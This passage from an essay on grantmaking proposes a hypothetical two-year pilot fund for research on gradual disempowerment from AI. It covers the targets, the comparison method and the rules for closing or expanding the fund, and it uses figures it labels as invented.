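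A rush of weak grants near a deadline suggests that staff are trying to use up the money. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) studied purchases by the US federal government, whose agencies usually lose money they haven't spent by the end of the year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and IT projects bought at the end of the year got much lower quality ratings. In a working-paper version, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) found neither a rush nor a drop in quality in IT spending at the one agency that could carry this money over. Grants differ from IT contracts, but an expiring budget creates the same incentive to spend. A funder can reduce that incentive by letting unspent money carry over or return to the common pot, and by not treating an underspent budget as a sign of failure.

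Officers can also keep passing a proposal to one another, as happened with the voter study in the first example. Long waits and files with several transfers are signs of this. A simple remedy is to allow only one transfer, so that the second officer has to judge the proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets the people who make its quick first grants send an application to a theme round if they think it has a better chance there, so applicants don't have to guess where to apply.

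Other programmes may stop funding the subject because it now has its own category. According to La Rocque and Kibbe, one advantage of special funds is that regular programmes can concentrate on their own goals. For gradual disempowerment, this could cancel the benefit of a separate fund. If other officers spent $4 million a year on related work and cut it to $2.5 million when a $1.5 million fund opened, the subject would have no more money than before. An audit of the new fund alone would not reveal this, so the funder has to keep tagging grants in every category.

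The last failure affects work that addresses several risks. Suppose a project needs to do 8 units of good to get funded, and a study of how officials check AI decisions would do 6 units of good against misalignment and 5 against gradual disempowerment. Each officer counts only the benefit to her own category and rejects the study, although its total benefit is 11. The British 51% rule creates a similar problem for a project split evenly between two councils. If proposals tagged with two categories are rejected more often than equally good proposals tagged with one, officers should add up all the benefits before deciding how to share the cost.

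### A two-year pilot

A hypothetical funder spends $100 million a year on AI risks. Its files contain few proposals on gradual disempowerment and no clear reasons for rejecting them, so it opens a two-year, $3 million exploratory fund, equal to 1.5% of its AI risk spending over that time. All the figures below are invented.

| Use | Amount ($) |
|---|---|
| Twelve grants averaging $200,000 | 2,400,000 |
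| Twelve planning grants of $25,000 | 300,000 |
| Evaluators and part of an officer's time | 200,000 |
| Measuring the results | 100,000 |
| Total | 3,000,000 |

Measurement takes 3.3% of the money. The Hewlett Foundation (2018) aimed to spend about 2% of its programme budget on evaluation and had reached 1.3% in 2016. A small pilot needs a larger share because reading and comparing proposals costs about the same whether the grants are large or small.

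One officer should run the fund, so that what she learns from one grant can inform the next. La Rocque and Kibbe warn that a generalist may struggle with complex or technical grants. Hewlett had a newly hired specialist in economics and international relations manage its $10 million exploration. Someone who knows political economy could run this pilot, with an engineer to advise her on what AI systems can do.

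The officer should limit each grant to about $400,000, so that one bad choice can't ruin the pilot. The Bechtel foundation once promised more than $10 million towards a museum for veterans, and cancelled the grant after the museum's fundraising failed and half its board resigned. The foundation had paid out about half the money by then, and might have lost more if it hadn't made the payments depend on matching donations.

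Bridgespan (2016), a consultancy for charities and donors, recommends that a philanthropic pilot start with specific goals or hypotheses and a commitment to track whether it meets them. Before the first grant, the funder should write down its targets and show them to people who doubt the category is needed. These sceptics may well find a target that the pilot could meet without achieving anything. Hewlett did something similar for its work on polarisation, when its evaluators collected anonymous criticism from 17 outside experts.

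**Fundable proposals.** The first target is 15 fundable proposals over the two years. A proposal counts as fundable if the new evaluators would support it even at the expense of another programme. The fund can afford only 12 grants, so 15 would leave it some choice. The total number of applications would be a worse target, since a popular call can attract hundreds of weak ones. The British pilot got 979 outline applications in its first round and made 36 awards, though some of the rejected ones may have been good proposals that it couldn't afford.

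At least half the grant money should go to projects that the funder's existing programmes wouldn't have supported. To check this, the pilot's officer sends each fundable proposal, with the new evaluators' assessment, to the existing programme that fits it best. Before the pilot's funding decision is made, that programme's officer has to state in writing whether she would fund the project from her own programme. Asking the applicants isn't enough, because they can't predict other people's decisions.

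Her answer also helps show what caused the neglect. If she says yes to most proposals once she has read an expert assessment, the proposals needed better evaluators rather than money set aside for them. If she rejects proposals that are better than her weakest grants, the problem is her priorities or her budget.

She might say no because she hopes the pilot will pay. To make that riskier, the pilot can fund its strongest proposals and choose among the others by lot. With 17 fundable proposals, for example, it could pick the best seven and draw five of the remaining ten. UKRI used partial randomisation in its own pilot to allocate money fairly when demand was too high. Here it would also let the funder check a year later whether the five unlucky applicants found money elsewhere. Five is too few for a precise estimate, but if four of them did, the pilot probably isn't adding much.

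The funder then compares the pilot's 12 grants with the 12 grants that its other programmes came closest to rejecting, since those are the ones it would give up to expand the pilot. The average alignment grant would be the wrong comparison, because the funder would keep paying for the best alignment work in any case.

Five readers get the proposals in pairs, one from each group, without the names of the applicants or the programme that funded them. They decide by majority vote which proposal in each pair would do more good per dollar. The comparison can't be completely blind, because the topic will often show which group a proposal comes from. A study of tax and voting, for example, is clearly not about deceptive AI. The funder should choose readers with different views of the problem and publish how each one voted. It also has to tell them how bad to consider a rich but powerless humanity,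 so that differences in values aren't mistaken for disagreements about the projects.

Twelve pairs give only a rough answer. If the two groups were equally good, so that each pair was a coin toss, the pilot would still win three or fewer pairs about 7% of the time and fewer than six about 39% of the time. A narrow defeat would therefore be only weak evidence that the pilot's group is worse, though a very poor result would be informative.

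**Spending elsewhere.** The last target is that other programmes' spending on related work stays within 10% of its pre-pilot level, which was $4 million a year in this example.

### When to expand, merge or close

The funder applies these rules in order when the two years are over, and stops at the first one that fits.

1. Close the fund if it found fewer than eight fundable proposals or won no more than a quarter of the comparisons.
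2. Merge it into the existing programmes if their officers would have paid for more than half of its grants by value. The money returns to the common pot, and the new evaluators and criteria stay.
3. Expand it to $3 million a year for three years if it met all four targets, which for the comparison means winning at least half the pairs.
4. Otherwise, continue for one more year at $1.5 million. If the fund still doesn't qualify for expansion after that, merge it.

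Suppose the evaluators find 17 fundable proposals and the pilot's grants win seven of the 12 comparisons. Existing officers would have funded three of the 12 grants, together worth $600,000, so 75% of the money went to projects they would have turned down. But their own spending on related work has fallen from $4 million to $3.4 million a year. Over two years, that drop adds up to $1.2 million, half of the pilot's $2.4 million in grants.

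The fund has met every target except the last, so it gets one more year. The extra year is useful only if somebody asks the other officers why they cut back. They may have sent good applicants to the new fund, in which case the director can tell them to restore the $600,000 a year and check that they do. But if the drop came from a large grant ending during the pilot, the new category didn't cause it. The funder should list the large grants due to end during the pilot before it starts, so that the officers can't use this explanation for any drop afterwards.

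Two years is long enough to judge proposals but not to learn whether the projects helped anyone keep their influence, because many of the planning grants will only just have produced a full proposal. So even a successful pilot justifies at most three more years of funding. The funder could consider a permanent set-aside later, if strong proposals keep arriving and existing officers keep refusing them.

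The funder should promise the full amount of each grant at the start, so that closing the fund only stops new grants. Otherwise a researcher halfway through interviewing officials could lose her salary because other people wrote too few proposals. *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives*, a study of how a foundation ended one of its programmes, found that leaving is difficult but doesn't have to undo what the grantees achieved. Applicants should know the pilot's end date and closing rules before they apply, because some may be giving up a secure job for a two-year grant.
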